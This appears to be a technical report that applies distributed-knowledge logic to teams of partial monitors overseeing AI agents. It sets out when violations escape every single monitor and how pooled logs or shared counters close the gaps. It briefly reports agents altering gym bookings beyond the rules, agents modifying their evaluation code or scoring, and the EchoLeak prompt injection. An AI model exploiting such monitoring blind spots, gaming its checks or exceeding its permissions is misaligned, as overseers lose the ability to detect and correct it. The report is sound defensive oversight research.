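# What a Team of Partial Monitors Can Know About an AI Agent

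## Monitors, trajectories and what it means for a monitor to know

An AI agent is a computer system in which an AI model, usually a large language model, pursues a goal by taking actions such as opening files, running code, searching the web and sending messages. Monitoring an agent means recording and examining those actions to notice when it does something its operators have forbidden. Several monitors, some of them people and some of them programs, often share this work, and each has access to only part of what happens. In the 1980s, computer scientists developed a theory of what one processor in a network can determine about events elsewhere in it. Their definitions apply almost unchanged to what monitors can find out, individually or together.

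*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the loop that drives an agent. The model plans a step, acts on its surroundings through tools, observes the outcome, and starts again. A harness, which is ordinary software around the model, translates the model's output into actions and their results into new input. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of events in one run of the agent, from the first instruction to the last action. It also includes events around the agent that bear on whether it had permission to act, such as a manager's entry in an approvals register.

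Trajectories can be very long. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that take thousands of actions and generate millions of tokens of reasoning, a token being a word or a piece of one. Oversight has to cover the whole run, since steps that look harmless one by one can add up to something forbidden. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed in unfamiliar ways during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access and added trajectory-level monitoring, among other things, before partly restoring access.

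### Why several monitors share the work

One reason is volume. OpenAI runs an automated monitor over its internal coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories in five months, and its latest version reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of its end. People cannot read that fast. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, adds that agent logs are often repetitive or loosely structured, which makes the informative parts hard to extract. Storing and reading the logs also costs money. A simple filter on outgoing email may be cheap enough to run every time, but a strong model reading every token is not.

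Security engineers also want monitors that differ from one another. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends several independent monitoring systems that check the agent's reports against system logs, and layers of safeguards from rule-based filters to specialised machine-learning detectors. Some of this division of oversight copies how firms already govern their staff. Reid and colleagues point to the old practice of separating duties, under which nobody can both initiate and approve a consequential action. A firm that follows it will tend to keep approvals outside the system where the agent works, and so out of view of whoever watches that system.

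Much of the division, though, is not deliberate. An agent acts through tools, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that these may operate outside the boundary that the operator monitors. In August the Directorate (2026) discussed a case reported by ABC News in which a user asked an AI assistant to make a booking at an Australian gym. The assistant altered the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. Presumably the assistant's operator had a record of the conversation and the gym had a record of the bookings, but neither had both.

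Even within a single service, different parties hold different parts of the record, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes. Developers and deployers may hold the model's reasoning traces and the system's documentation, which outsiders reporting an incident usually lack. Users may be the only ones who know which accounts they connected or how they had configured their browser. If an agent works in a browser, its log consists of snapshots of pages, which may not show whether somebody agreed to a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

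Confidentiality keeps different parties' records of an agent's activity separate. Activity logs can contain personal information, so companies limit how long they keep them and who may see them. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which the developer stores nothing by default. A developer bound by such an agreement has little to examine, so any later inquiry depends on what others kept.

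EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, illustrates this in an investigation after the fact. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot, which had access to the inbox, would disclose private data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues tried to reconstruct the causes from the public advisories but only partly succeeded, because the advisories describe what happened but omit the intermediate prompts, the reasoning traces and the details of Copilot's defences against injected instructions. Microsoft may well have had all of this information, so the case shows only that people outside the company lacked the full record, not that nobody had it.

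Kirgis and colleagues describe how, when evaluators test an agent, its instructions come partly from the benchmark (the set of test tasks), partly from the scaffold (the tools and prompts around the model) and partly from the company that provides the model. Evaluators have much better access, but because of this split it can still take them real effort to work out exactly what the agent saw, even in a test they set up themselves.

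### Views and indistinguishable trajectories

Monitor i's *view* of a trajectory t, written P_i(t), is the sequence of events in t that i sees, in their original order. The map P_i is called a projection. Suppose an agent reads a price list, reads a customer file, writes a draft and emails a supplier. A monitor that sees only file reads has the view "price list, customer file". A monitor that sees only outgoing messages has the view "email to supplier". A monitor that sees only approvals has an empty view, and if its log is complete, this means nobody approved anything.

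Two trajectories t and u are *indistinguishable* to monitor i when they give it the same view, P_i(t) = P_i(u). This relation sorts all trajectories into groups. The monitor can tell which group contains the actual trajectory, but cannot distinguish that trajectory from any others in the group.

Small choices about logging change these groups. In *Runtime Verification*, lecture notes on checking systems while they run, Bollig (2026) mostly uses a convention in which an unseen event leaves a blank, so the observer can still count steps. In one of his examples, a system emits the same visible signal at every step, except that an invisible error replaces one signal. An observer who sees the blank can infer the error. This report uses a variant that Bollig also gives, in which the blank is deleted too, and the faulty run then looks exactly like a healthy one. Timestamps or sequence numbers on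 log entries can therefore carry information about events that the log omits.

### Individual knowledge

The standard definition of knowledge for such observers comes from Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*. Let T be the set of trajectories that could occur, and let φ be some statement about a trajectory, such as "the agent sent something outside the company". Then:

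K_i φ holds at t exactly when φ is true of every trajectory u in T with P_i(u) = P_i(t).

The formula K_i φ means "monitor i knows φ". A monitor knows a fact when the fact holds in every possible trajectory that fits its view. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) illustrates the idea with a walker in sunny San Francisco who has no news of London. It is sunny where he stands in every state of the world that fits his information, so he knows it is sunny there. It is raining in London in only some of those states, so he does not know whether it is raining there. News from London would rule out some of the states, and the fewer that remain, the more he knows.

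Halpern and Moses define knowledge at a moment within a run, so an observer can learn as events unfold. The definition above simplifies theirs by considering only finished trajectories. A monitor that has to raise an alarm partway through a trajectory has a harder problem, because its view is also consistent with many possible futures.

Under this definition, a monitor can know only what is true, provided the actual trajectory belongs to T, because that trajectory is then always among those that fit the monitor's view. The definition does not depend on how, or whether, the monitor reaches the conclusion. Fagin and colleagues treat knowledge as something an outsider, such as the system's designer, ascribes to a component, and they are willing to ascribe it even to a wire. K_i therefore marks the limit of what any monitor with view P_i could soundly conclude. A real monitor, especially a language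 model with a long log to read, may conclude much less.

### Three monitors and one rule

We use one small example throughout. A company lets an agent handle correspondence. The one rule is that the agent must not read a customer file and send something outside the company in the same run unless an approval is on record. Three monitors watch the agent.

- Monitor R sees whether the agent read a customer file (r = 1 if it did, 0 if not).
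- Monitor S sees whether the agent sent anything outside (s = 1 or 0).
- Monitor A sees whether an approval is on record (a = 1 or 0).

Writing the three values in the order r, s, a gives eight combinations, from 000 to 111. All eight are possible, and the only violation is 110: file read, message sent, no approval. The example is deliberately crude. It ignores the order of events, and it does not ask whether the message contained anything from the file. Its merit is that every claim about knowledge comes down to checking a short list, as with monitor R:

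- If r = 0, the trajectories that fit R's view are 000, 001, 010 and 011. None is a violation, so R knows that there was none.
- If r = 1, they are 100, 101, 110 and 111. One is a violation and three are not, so R does not know either way.

### Which trajectories count as possible

These results depend on the assumption that all eight combinations can occur. Suppose instead that the harness blocks every outside message that lacks an approval. Then T no longer contains 010 or 110. When r = 1, only 100, 101 and 111 fit R's view. None of these is a violation, so R knows that no violation has occurred. R's observations are the same as before, and its added knowledge comes entirely from the assumption about the harness.

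If the assumption is wrong, the conclusion may be wrong too. The Australian Signals Directorate describes one way this could happen. Software checks an agent's permissions once at start-up instead of at each request, and an attacker exploits an "allow" decision that is out of date. If an unapproved message goes out this way, the actual trajectory is 110 and R's conclusion of "no violation" is false. The guarantee that whatever a monitor knows is true holds only for trajectories in T.

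So it matters who draws up T. For processors running a fixed protocol, Halpern and Moses identify a system with the set of its possible runs, which follows from the protocol and assumptions about the network and surroundings. A language model has no comparable protocol, and the Australian Signals Directorate notes that agents may act differently on prompts that appear identical. People therefore have to draw up T, chiefly the engineers who build the harness and grant permissions, along with the security staff who decide which attacks and failures to take seriously. Bollig distinguishes systems by how much their models reveal, and an agent in a known harness is probably best thought of as what Bollig calls a gray box, because the engineers can list the actions that the tools allow but cannot say which ones the model will choose.

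Bollig also describes the most cautious option, which is to count every sequence of events as possible. A monitor then knows only what follows from the events in its own view. Narrowing T can only add to what monitors know, because it leaves them fewer trajectories to check, but each narrowing also risks excluding a trajectory that later occurs.

The failures seen so far are a reason for caution. Kirgis and colleagues cite agents that modified the code meant to evaluate them, or exploited bugs in the scoring, in ways the designers had not foreseen. OpenAI paused access to its long-running model because of failures that its existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and a set compiled from the runs in those evaluations would probably have left them out. Admitting all eight combinations in the example follows the cautious policy, but it leaves R undecided whenever the agent has read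 a customer file.

When r = 1, R cannot tell, and this raises the questions that occupy the rest of the subject. Another monitor may be able to tell. If none can, the three views combined may still settle the matter, which theorists call distributed knowledge. The monitors would then have to exchange something, and whether they share their full evidence or only a one-word verdict greatly affects privacy and the resources used. If they must respond jointly, for instance by each cutting off part of the agent's access at the same moment, the theory requires common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

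## What the monitors know together: distributed knowledge

Take run 110, the one violation in the example. None of the three monitors can recognise it alone, but each can rule out half of the possibilities:

- R saw a file read, so it considers 100, 101, 110 and 111 possible.
- S saw an outgoing message, so it considers 010, 011, 110 and 111 possible.
- A has no approval on record, so it considers 000, 010, 100 and 110 possible.

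Only 110 is on all three lists. R's and S's lists have 110 and 111 in common, and 111 is not on A's list. Anyone who held all three lists would know that the agent had broken the rule. No two lists are enough. R's and S's lists leave open that somebody approved the message, R's and A's that nothing went out, and S's and A's that the agent never opened a customer file.

The monitors' *distributed knowledge* is what the three lists jointly imply. They have it as soon as the evidence exists, even if nobody compares the lists.

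### The definition

Halpern and Moses obtain the formula by a small change to the one for individual knowledge. Let G be a group of monitors. Then:

D_G φ holds at t exactly when φ is true of every trajectory u in T with P_i(u) = P_i(t) for all i in G.

The only new phrase is "for all i in G". Each monitor's view is consistent with a set of trajectories, and the group has distributed knowledge of φ exactly when φ is true in every trajectory in the intersection of these sets. A trajectory in which φ is false prevents this only if no monitor in the group can rule it out.

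The group is then equivalent to one observer who has all the members' views, each labelled with the member it came from. Halpern and Moses call this collection the *joint view*. D_G φ holds exactly when this observer would know φ. So distributed knowledge is always true, provided that T contains the actual trajectory, and for a group of one it is that monitor's own knowledge. As Fagin and colleagues note, a larger group has at least as much distributed knowledge as any smaller group inside it, because an extra monitor can shorten the shared list but never lengthen it.

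The shared list need not shrink to a single entry. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015) has an example with two mothers, Alice and Betty. Each has a daughter who is either at the playground or at the library, and a girl who is at the playground without the other must phone her mother. Suppose neither phone rings. Alice considers three arrangements possible: both girls at the playground, both at the library, or only Betty's daughter at the playground. Betty's list is the same except that its last entry has only Alice's daughter at the playground. Only the first two arrangements are on both lists, so the mothers have distributed knowledge that the girls are in the same place, but not of which place it is. Neither mother alone knows that the girls are together. Each mother's only evidence is that her phone did not ring, much as monitor A's evidence in run 110 is an empty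 register.

### Someone knows, everyone knows

Halpern and Moses place distributed knowledge at the bottom of a ladder. On the next rung, *someone knows* φ: K_i φ holds for at least one monitor i in the group. Above that, *everyone knows* φ: K_i φ holds for all of them. Common knowledge is at the top. Each rung implies the ones below it. For the three monitors and the question whether the agent broke the rule, the lower rungs look like this:

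| r s a | Violation? | Monitors that know whether there was one | Someone knows | Everyone knows | Distributed knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | no | R, S | yes | no | yes |
| 001 | no | R, S, A | yes | yes | yes |
| 010 | no | R | yes | no | yes |
| 011 | no | R, A | yes | no | yes |
| 100 | no | S | yes | no | yes |
| 101 | no | S, A | yes | no | yes |
| 110 | **yes** | none | no | no | yes |
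| 111 | no | A | yes | no | yes |

Every monitor knows the answer in only one case, 001, where the agent touched no customer file, sent nothing and had an approval. At least one monitor knows it in seven cases, all except the violation itself, so the example fails the condition that at least one monitor can always tell. It satisfies joint observability because the monitors together know the answer in every case, as the last column shows.

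A group can know something that none of its members knows, as row 110 shows. This matters in practice because a monitor can raise a justified alarm only if it knows something itself. In row 110 the company has all the evidence it needs, but no alarm goes off.

Halpern and Moses point out that if several processors share one memory and their knowledge depends only on its contents, all the rungs coincide, including common knowledge. Monitors that all read the same complete log would be in that position. With separate memories, the rungs differ, and moving a fact up takes work. Halpern and Moses call the step from distributed knowledge to any higher rung *fact discovery*. Their example is deadlock, in which processors wait for one another in a circle and none can proceed. No processor sees the whole circle, but the system has distributed knowledge of it, and a detection algorithm gathers enough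 of the evidence in one place for some processor to know about the deadlock. Pooling the monitors' views is fact discovery in the same sense.

### Overlaying the partitions

We can also reach this result more visually. Each monitor divides the trajectories into groups whose members it cannot tell apart. Mathematicians call this division a *partition* and the groups *cells*. Fagin and colleagues characterise distributed knowledge through the *join* of the monitors' partitions, which is the coarsest partition that is at least as fine as each of them. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, pictures a partition as a grid drawn over the space of possibilities, and the join as several grids laid on top of one another. Two trajectories share a cell of the overlay only if no grid has a line between them.

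In the example, R separates the four trajectories with r = 0 from the four with r = 1, and S separates them by their second digit. Together they produce four cells of two trajectories each: {000, 001}, {010, 011}, {100, 101} and {110, 111}. The first three cells contain no violation, so R and S together can rule out a violation in six of the eight cases. The last cell contains the violation and a permitted run. Adding A splits every cell in two, which leaves one trajectory in each, so the three monitors together can identify the trajectory exactly.

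Mahran studies what a judge can certify about a model when evaluating AI systems, but the basic lemma applies to any observer. Anything an observer computes from what it perceives has the same value throughout a cell. Even if R and S gave their joint view to the best model available, with unlimited time to reason, its answer would be the same for 110 and 111.

### When another monitor helps

A company that already has some monitors may want to know whether one more would add anything. Mahran gives an exact criterion:

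*Adding monitor m to group G makes the group's overlay finer exactly when m separates two trajectories in T that the whole group confuses.*

This holds because each cell of the new overlay is the part of an old cell that lies inside one of m's cells. If m separates two trajectories in the same old cell, it splits that cell. If m separates no such pair, every old cell lies entirely inside one of m's cells, so adding m leaves the overlay unchanged.

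Copies of a monitor therefore add no discrimination. Five instances of S watching the same outgoing mail all draw the same distinction. As Mahran puts it, "Two monitors that draw the same distinctions are one monitor." Adding monitors to a team helps only if they draw different distinctions.

A monitor can also be redundant without being a copy of another monitor, because its value depends on the group it joins. Suppose the company buys a product that raises a flag whenever the agent has both read a customer file and sent a message. Its partition differs from R's and from S's, and it couldn't replace either of them. But R and S together already make every distinction it makes, so adding it to the pair doesn't change their distributed knowledge.

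A new monitor may also distinguish more trajectories without helping the group check the rule in question. Suppose that, for confidentiality, a new monitor can consult the approvals register only for runs in which the agent left customer files alone. Adding it to R and S separates 000 from 001 and 010 from 011, which makes the overlay finer and satisfies Mahran's criterion. But it does not split {110, 111}, the only cell that mattered for the rule. A particular fact φ therefore needs a stricter test. If φ is true at t but the group does not yet know it, a new monitor lets the group know φ at t exactly when it separates t from every trajectory in t's cell in which φ is false. A company that wants to improve its oversight should therefore list the cells that mix good and bad trajectories and look for a monitor that splits one of them.

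A second reading of the same log can still help. In Mahran's theory, a partition depends on what the observer can tell apart, which may be less than what its log contains. Two language models with the same log can therefore have different partitions, and one may notice a distinction that the other misses. A second sample from the same model has the same partition in Mahran's account and adds nothing to the overlay, but in practice it could correct a mistake in the first. Both kinds of repetition can bring real monitors closer to the limit set by their log, though neither can recover an event that the log omits. The criterion also assumes that every reading is accurate, which may not hold when the agent can write to a channel that a monitor reads.

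### Whether the monitors can get there by talking

Halpern and Moses also describe distributed knowledge in words, as what someone would know if they knew everything each member of the group knows. This description differs from the formula in one respect. The formula intersects sets of trajectories, whereas the description combines pieces of knowledge, which the members need words for if they are to pass them on.

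*Group Knowledge Isn't Always Distributed (Neither Is It Always Implicit)*, first presented in 1995 by van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer, makes this gap precise. They start with a case in which talking works. One computer scientist has proved a lemma, a second has proved another, and a third has proved that the two lemmas together imply P ≠ NP. If the three meet, they can assemble the proof. In general, what they call the *principle of full communication* requires that whenever a group has distributed knowledge of φ, there are sentences φ_1, ..., φ_m, each known to one of the members, that together logically imply φ. They then construct a model in which the principle fails.

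A small change to the running example reproduces the four-state version of their model. The company has two customers, Ash and Birch. In every run the agent reads one customer's file and writes to one customer. It may write only to the customer whose file it has read. R now sees whose file the agent read, and S sees who received the message. There are four possible trajectories, written here as file–recipient pairs. Ash–Ash and Birch–Birch are permitted, while Ash–Birch and Birch–Ash are violations.

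Suppose the run is Ash–Ash. R considers Ash–Ash and Ash–Birch possible, while S considers Ash–Ash and Birch–Ash possible. Only Ash–Ash is in both sets, so the monitors have distributed knowledge that the agent followed the rule.

Now restrict what the monitors can say. Their vocabulary contains the word "violation", the logical words "not", "and" and "or", and phrases of the form "R knows that ..." and "S knows that ...". It has no names for the customers. Under this restriction neither monitor can tell the other anything useful, for the following reason:

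1. Swapping Ash and Birch throughout turns Ash–Ash into Birch–Birch and Ash–Birch into Birch–Ash. It leaves violations as violations, and it leaves intact which trajectories each monitor confuses.
2. The vocabulary cannot express which customer is which, so any sentence in it that is true of a trajectory is also true of the trajectory's mirror image.
3. Whatever R knows is true of both Ash–Ash and Ash–Birch, the trajectories that fit its view. By step 2 it is also true of Birch–Birch and Birch–Ash, and so of all four.
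4. A sentence that is true of all four trajectories excludes none of them. S knows it already.

The same argument applies to S. Each monitor can truthfully say "I do not know whether there was a violation", but that is true in every run. Two real monitors given a reporting form with boxes for "violation", "no violation" and "unknown" would likewise both tick "unknown" every time, although anyone comparing their logs could immediately see whether there was a violation.

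Forwarding the raw views to the coordinator solves the problem. R knows that the file was Ash's, S knows that the recipient was Ash, and both statements are true in only one trajectory. In any group, a monitor's report of its full view is true in exactly the trajectories that fit that view, so the trajectories that fit every monitor's report form the intersection in Halpern and Moses's formula. The coordinator also needs to know T and which view came from which monitor. However, forwarding the raw views gives the coordinator everything the monitors saw, including the customers' names, which may be the reason the company separated the logs.

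Full logs are not always necessary. Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that the principle holds whenever the set of possibilities is finite and, for any two of them, some sentence of the language is true of one and false of the other. The proof relies on each trajectory then having a description that fits it alone. A monitor can use these descriptions to tell R which trajectories on R's list it has ruled out. R deletes these, and once every monitor has reported, R is left with the intersection. In the original example with eight trajectories, the phrases "file read", "message sent" and "no approval" are enough. The form in the Ash and Birch case would work if it had a field for the customer.

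Logicians still use both conceptions. Galimullin and Kuijer (2025), in *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge*, attribute this to different intuitions. On one view, a group can use only what its members can put into words. On the other, how the information travels doesn't matter, and the members might as well merge their databases. The paper compares twelve definitions, which vary in what the members may share, how much of it, in what order, and whether one member or all of them must end up learning the fact. The intersection definition is the broadest, since anything a group can learn under any of the others is also distributed knowledge in the intersection sense. This makes it the right definition for proving limits on oversight. If the intersection still contains both a violation and a permitted run, no reporting format will let the monitors determine which occurred. Even when the intersection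 does settle the question, a particular format may convey too little for the monitors to learn the answer.

Galimullin and Kuijer show that when each member contributes a single sentence, it makes no difference whether the members speak at once or in turn, or whether one member or all of them must learn the fact. The member who would learn φ can add a conditional to its own sentence: "if the rest of you tell me these things, φ follows." Everyone who hears all the sentences can then conclude φ too. For monitors, this means that a fact that reaches the coordinator in this way could also reach the whole group, provided the monitors' sentences can express the conditional.

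Pooling information can change facts about what the monitors know. In run 110 the group has distributed knowledge that a violation occurred *and* that R does not know it. If the monitors pool their views and R learns of the violation, the second half of that statement becomes false, so R can never know the whole statement, only that it used to be true. *Resolving Distributed Knowledge* (2016) accordingly calls it a misconception that distributed knowledge is whatever a group could get to know by communicating. *Group knowledge and individual introspection* (2023) instead redefines the term to cover exactly what the members can establish through communication. The dispute does not affect the questions that monitors usually have to answer, since comparing logs after a run does not change what the agent did.

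### Supervisors that must act during the run

Engineers met the same problem in factories and communication networks, where several controllers each see some of the events in a process and can block some of them. *Know Means No* (Ricker and Rudie, 2000) applies the theory of knowledge to these controllers, called *supervisors*, and defines each one's view with the same kind of projection P_i used above. Under the rule that gives the paper its title, a supervisor blocks an event if it knows the event would be illegal, and otherwise lets it through. Monitor S would be a supervisor of this kind if it could hold messages back, but it would still not know whether the agent has read a customer file or whether anyone has approved the message.

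Ricker and Rudie prove that supervisors can enforce the rules exactly without communicating if and only if, whenever an illegal event is about to happen, at least one supervisor that can block it knows that it is illegal. Where this fails, the supervisors may still have distributed knowledge that the event is illegal. If they always do, the system has what Ricker and Rudie call *distributed observability*. One of their examples lacks it, because legality depends on which of two events came first and each supervisor sees only one of them.

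In another example, pooling observations is enough. Two supervisors can each block an event γ. The first sees only the event α, and once α has happened it cannot tell how far the rest of the process has gone. The second sees β and μ, and once both have happened it cannot tell whether α has happened too. Neither can decide alone whether to block γ, but they can decide by combining what they have seen.

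Here the supervisors may not need to exchange their views in full. Suppose that messages arrive instantly and that each supervisor sends a query as soon as it cannot decide about γ. The first supervisor sends a query only after it has seen α. If the second supervisor has received that query by the time it has seen β and μ, it can infer that α has happened.

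## Misbehaviour that no single monitor can recognise

Ricker and Rudie's supervisors can do without messages only if one of them always knows enough to block the illegal event. Similarly, a company that only wants to detect violations needs at least one of its monitors to know, unaided, whether a violation occurred in each run. In *Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems*, Tripakis and Rudie (2021) defined this condition exactly, named it *at least one can tell*, and worked out how to check it.

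### At least one can tell

Divide the possible trajectories T into the good ones, which the rules permit, and the bad ones, which are violations. Monitor i *can tell* about a trajectory t when every trajectory that gives i the same view is on the same side of this division as t. Monitor i then knows whether there was a violation. The condition is:

For every t in T, some monitor i can tell about t.

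Its negation shows what a failure looks like. A bad trajectory t escapes every monitor exactly when:

for each monitor i, there is a good trajectory u_i with P_i(u_i) = P_i(t).

The subscript on u matters because each monitor may have a different innocent explanation for what it saw. In run 110, for instance, R's explanation may be that nothing went out (100), S's that the agent never opened a customer file (010), and A's that it did neither (000). None of these explanations fits all three views. Pooling the views fails to reveal a bad trajectory only if a single good trajectory matches it for every monitor.

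With n monitors, a counterexample to "at least one can tell" therefore consists of up to n + 1 trajectories, whereas a counterexample to joint observability needs only two. Tripakis and Rudie credit a student, Martijn Goorden, with noticing the difference in an example from one of Tripakis's lectures, where the observers could settle the question by combining their views, but none could settle it alone.

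The condition can also fail on a good trajectory, if each monitor is unable to distinguish it from some violation. No single monitor can then clear the agent. In the running example, the condition fails only on the one violation, 110, which is the worse kind of failure for a company that relies on its monitors to raise alarms.

No single monitor recognises run 110 as a violation, for a reason that applies to many rules. Three facts together make the run a violation, and changing any one of them would make it permissible. A monitor that does not see one of these facts cannot distinguish 110 from the run in which only that fact is different. So only a monitor that sees all three could recognise the violation, and no number of more specialised monitors would satisfy the condition. This depends on those neighbouring runs being possible. If the agent never sent anything outside without first reading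 a customer file, a monitor that saw both messages and approvals would be enough.

Tripakis and Rudie give an equivalent version of the "at least one can tell" condition in terms of verdicts. Each monitor reports "violation", "no violation" or "unknown" from its own view alone. The condition holds exactly when the monitors can follow reporting rules under which every run gets at least one definite verdict and no definite verdict is wrong. Two monitors can't contradict each other under such rules, because both would have to be right. Whoever receives a definite verdict can act on it without consulting the other monitors.

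### Checking the condition by algorithm

For systems with finitely many states, an algorithm can decide whether the condition holds. It needs two finite automata, which are diagrams of states joined by arrows, each arrow carrying the name of an event. One automaton accepts all the possible runs and the other accepts the good ones. To look for violations that every monitor would miss, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

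1. For each monitor, take the automaton of good runs and make the arrows for events that the monitor cannot see silent. The result accepts every view that a good run could give this monitor.
2. At each state, add loops for the events that the monitor cannot see. The result accepts every sequence of events that this monitor could mistake for a good run.
3. Intersect these automata with one another and with the automaton of possible runs. This leaves the possible runs that every monitor could mistake for a good one.
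4. Check whether any of these runs is bad.

The algorithm then repeats the steps with good and bad swapped, to find good runs that no monitor can recognise as good. If neither search finds anything, the "at least one can tell" property holds.

Tripakis and Rudie bound the running time by a constant times p^(n+2) · m^(n+1), where p and m are the numbers of states in the automata of possible runs and good runs, and n is the number of monitors. With ten states in each automaton and three monitors, the bound is on the order of a billion steps, and each further monitor multiplies it by 100. *Decentralized Decision-Making for Finite-State Systems over Finite Alphabets is Undecidable* (Yin, 2026) notes that the time to check related conditions for supervisors is likewise polynomial in the size of the system but exponential in the number of observers. The computation is manageable for a few monitors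 and a coarse model. The model has to be coarse anyway, since engineers would have to reduce the agent's behaviour to events such as "customer file read", and the reliability of the answer depends on how well those events capture the behaviour.

When the condition holds, monitors need only a fixed amount of memory, however long the log. While reading, each monitor keeps two lists: the states that a good run with this view could have reached, and the states that a bad run could have reached. At the end it reports "violation" if only a bad run fits, "no violation" if only a good run fits, and "unknown" if both do. The number of possible lists can grow exponentially with the number of states, so a monitor may be far larger than the automata it was built from. Tripakis and Rudie suspect that these monitors cannot be built in polynomial time.

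### Approvals and executions

The example that Tripakis and Rudie use to separate their condition from joint observability is easy to adapt to oversight. Here a stands for an approval and b for the execution of an action. One monitor reads the approvals register, and another reads the execution log. In a good run, one approval precedes each execution, so the good runs are the empty run, ab, abab and so on, written (ab)*. The agent may also keep executing after its last approval, so the possible runs are (ab)*b*.

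Suppose the run is abb, in which the second execution has no approval. Two good runs provide the innocent explanations:

| Run | Approvals monitor sees | Executions monitor sees | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| abb | a | bb | **no** |
| ab | a | b | yes |
| abab | aa | bb | yes |

The approvals monitor cannot distinguish abb from ab, and the executions monitor cannot distinguish abb from abab, so neither can detect the violation alone. But comparing their counts reveals two executions and only one approval, which means that the agent broke the rule. For every possible run, equal counts mean that the run was good, and more executions than approvals mean that it was bad. The comparison also requires little data, since the number of digits in a count grows far more slowly than the log.

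Each monitor has a perfect record of its own kind of event, but that record is almost never enough to tell whether the agent misbehaved. A monitor that has seen k approvals can never rule out one extra execution at the end. A monitor that has seen k executions, where k is at least 1, can never rule out that all of them had approval, or that none did. The only run that either monitor can judge is the empty one, because the executions monitor's record then shows that nothing happened.

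A change to the logging can remove the problem without showing either monitor the other's records. Suppose both logs draw their sequence numbers from one shared counter. In a good run the events alternate, starting with an approval, so every execution has an even number. In abb the executions have the numbers 2 and 3. The executions monitor can detect the missing approval from the odd number, because the first unapproved execution always has an odd number.

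### Faults that come to light later

A verdict on a finished run may come too late to prevent harm. To raise an alarm while the agent is still working, monitors may have to infer an event they did not see from later events. Engineers call this task *diagnosis* and the hidden event a *fault*. For example, suppose an agent grants itself an extra permission in a system that nobody watches. If it then uses the permission, monitors may be able to infer the grant from the file log or the mail log.

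*A unified method to decentralized state inference and fault diagnosis/prediction* (Zhang, 2020) defines *co-diagnosability* for systems with several observers. A system is co-diagnosable if there is a number k such that, whenever a fault occurs and at least k further events follow, at least one monitor can detect with certainty that a fault has occurred. The same k must work for every fault, but a different monitor may detect the fault each time. For example, k = 10 is enough if the agent always uses its extra permission within ten events and every use appears unmistakably in one of the logs. Because k counts events, the delay may last seconds or weeks.

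If the agent stops fewer than k events after the fault, the definition is satisfied even if nobody has noticed the fault. Zhang distinguishes a stronger version that also covers runs that end this early. A company overseeing an agent would want the stronger version, because the forbidden action may well be the agent's last.

*Equivalence of Decentralized Observation, Diagnosis, and Control Problems in Discrete-event Systems* (Ritsuka and Rudie, 2022) shows how to translate diagnosis with a fixed delay of k events into the problem of sorting finished runs into good and bad, and back again. To turn diagnosis into sorting, one counts a run as bad if the fault is at least k events old. To turn sorting into diagnosis, one adds a hidden fault to the end of each bad run and sets the permitted delay to zero. The translation keeps the same rule for combining the monitors' outputs, so a method for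 one problem can also be used for the other.

#### Detection without a deadline

Even when a fault is certain to be detected eventually, there may be no limit on how long detection takes. Bollig gives an example with one observer. Without an error, a system emits the signal p at every step. After a hidden error, it continues to emit p for some finite time and then emits r forever. An observer who sees r therefore knows that an error occurred. But for every number k, there is a run in which p continues for more than k steps after the error, so no k satisfies the definition.

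The example relies on an assumption that rules out the run in which p continues forever after the error. Bollig notes that in a finite-state system where every infinite path counts as a possible run, eventual detection does imply a common bound. If the delay is long enough, the system and the innocent explanations must return to an earlier combination of states. They could then repeat the same loop forever, and the fault would never be detected.

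The wording of an oversight guarantee therefore determines whether discovery has a deadline. A guarantee that somebody will eventually review the agent's permissions makes discovery certain but sets no deadline, while requiring a review every thousand events does set one.

Zhang uses the same idea to test for co-diagnosability. The test runs the system alongside one fault-free copy for each monitor, which must give that monitor the same view as the real system. It then searches for a fault followed by a loop in which the real system keeps moving. The system can repeat such a loop any number of times, so no k is large enough. If there is no such loop, some k is large enough because the system has finitely many states. In one of Zhang's examples, the system has a fault and then keeps repeating an event that neither of two observers can see. Their views never change again, and both continue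 to fit a fault-free run.

#### Recognising faults and clearing clean runs

Bollig proves that a single observer can recognise every fault with a fixed delay if and only if it can confirm, with the same delay, that a run was free of faults. Two small systems show that this equivalence fails for a team.

In one system, a fault is always followed by a signal to exactly one of two monitors. Whichever monitor receives the signal recognises the fault a step later. Until a monitor recognises a fault, it has to allow for the possibility that one occurred long ago and the other monitor received the signal, so neither monitor can confirm that a run is clean.

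In the other system, a run begins with a signal to the first monitor, a signal to the second, or a fault and no signal. In a clean run, the monitor that receives the signal knows there was no fault. After a fault, each monitor sees nothing and cannot rule out that the other received a signal, so neither recognises the fault. Monitors R, S and A are in the same position as these two monitors.

#### Allowing for chance

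Zhang's definition treats every possible run alike, however improbable. Suppose that after a fault, each further event has a one-in-two chance of revealing it to one monitor, independently of the other events. The fault can stay hidden for a thousand events, so the system is not co-diagnosable, but the chance that it is still hidden after ten events is only 1 in 1,024. *Decentralized Failure Diagnosis of Stochastic Discrete Event Systems* therefore defines a probabilistic version, in which at least one monitor's chance of missing the fault must become sufficiently small within a finite delay.

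### A limit on any detector

Probabilities also matter for finished runs. Every violation in the running example involves reading a customer file. Suppose only a fifth of permitted runs do. If monitor R raised an alarm at every file read, it would catch all the violations and flag 20% of the permitted runs. This evidence doesn't count as knowledge under the definition, and R can never know that a violation has occurred, because at least one permitted run, however rare, matches what R observes.

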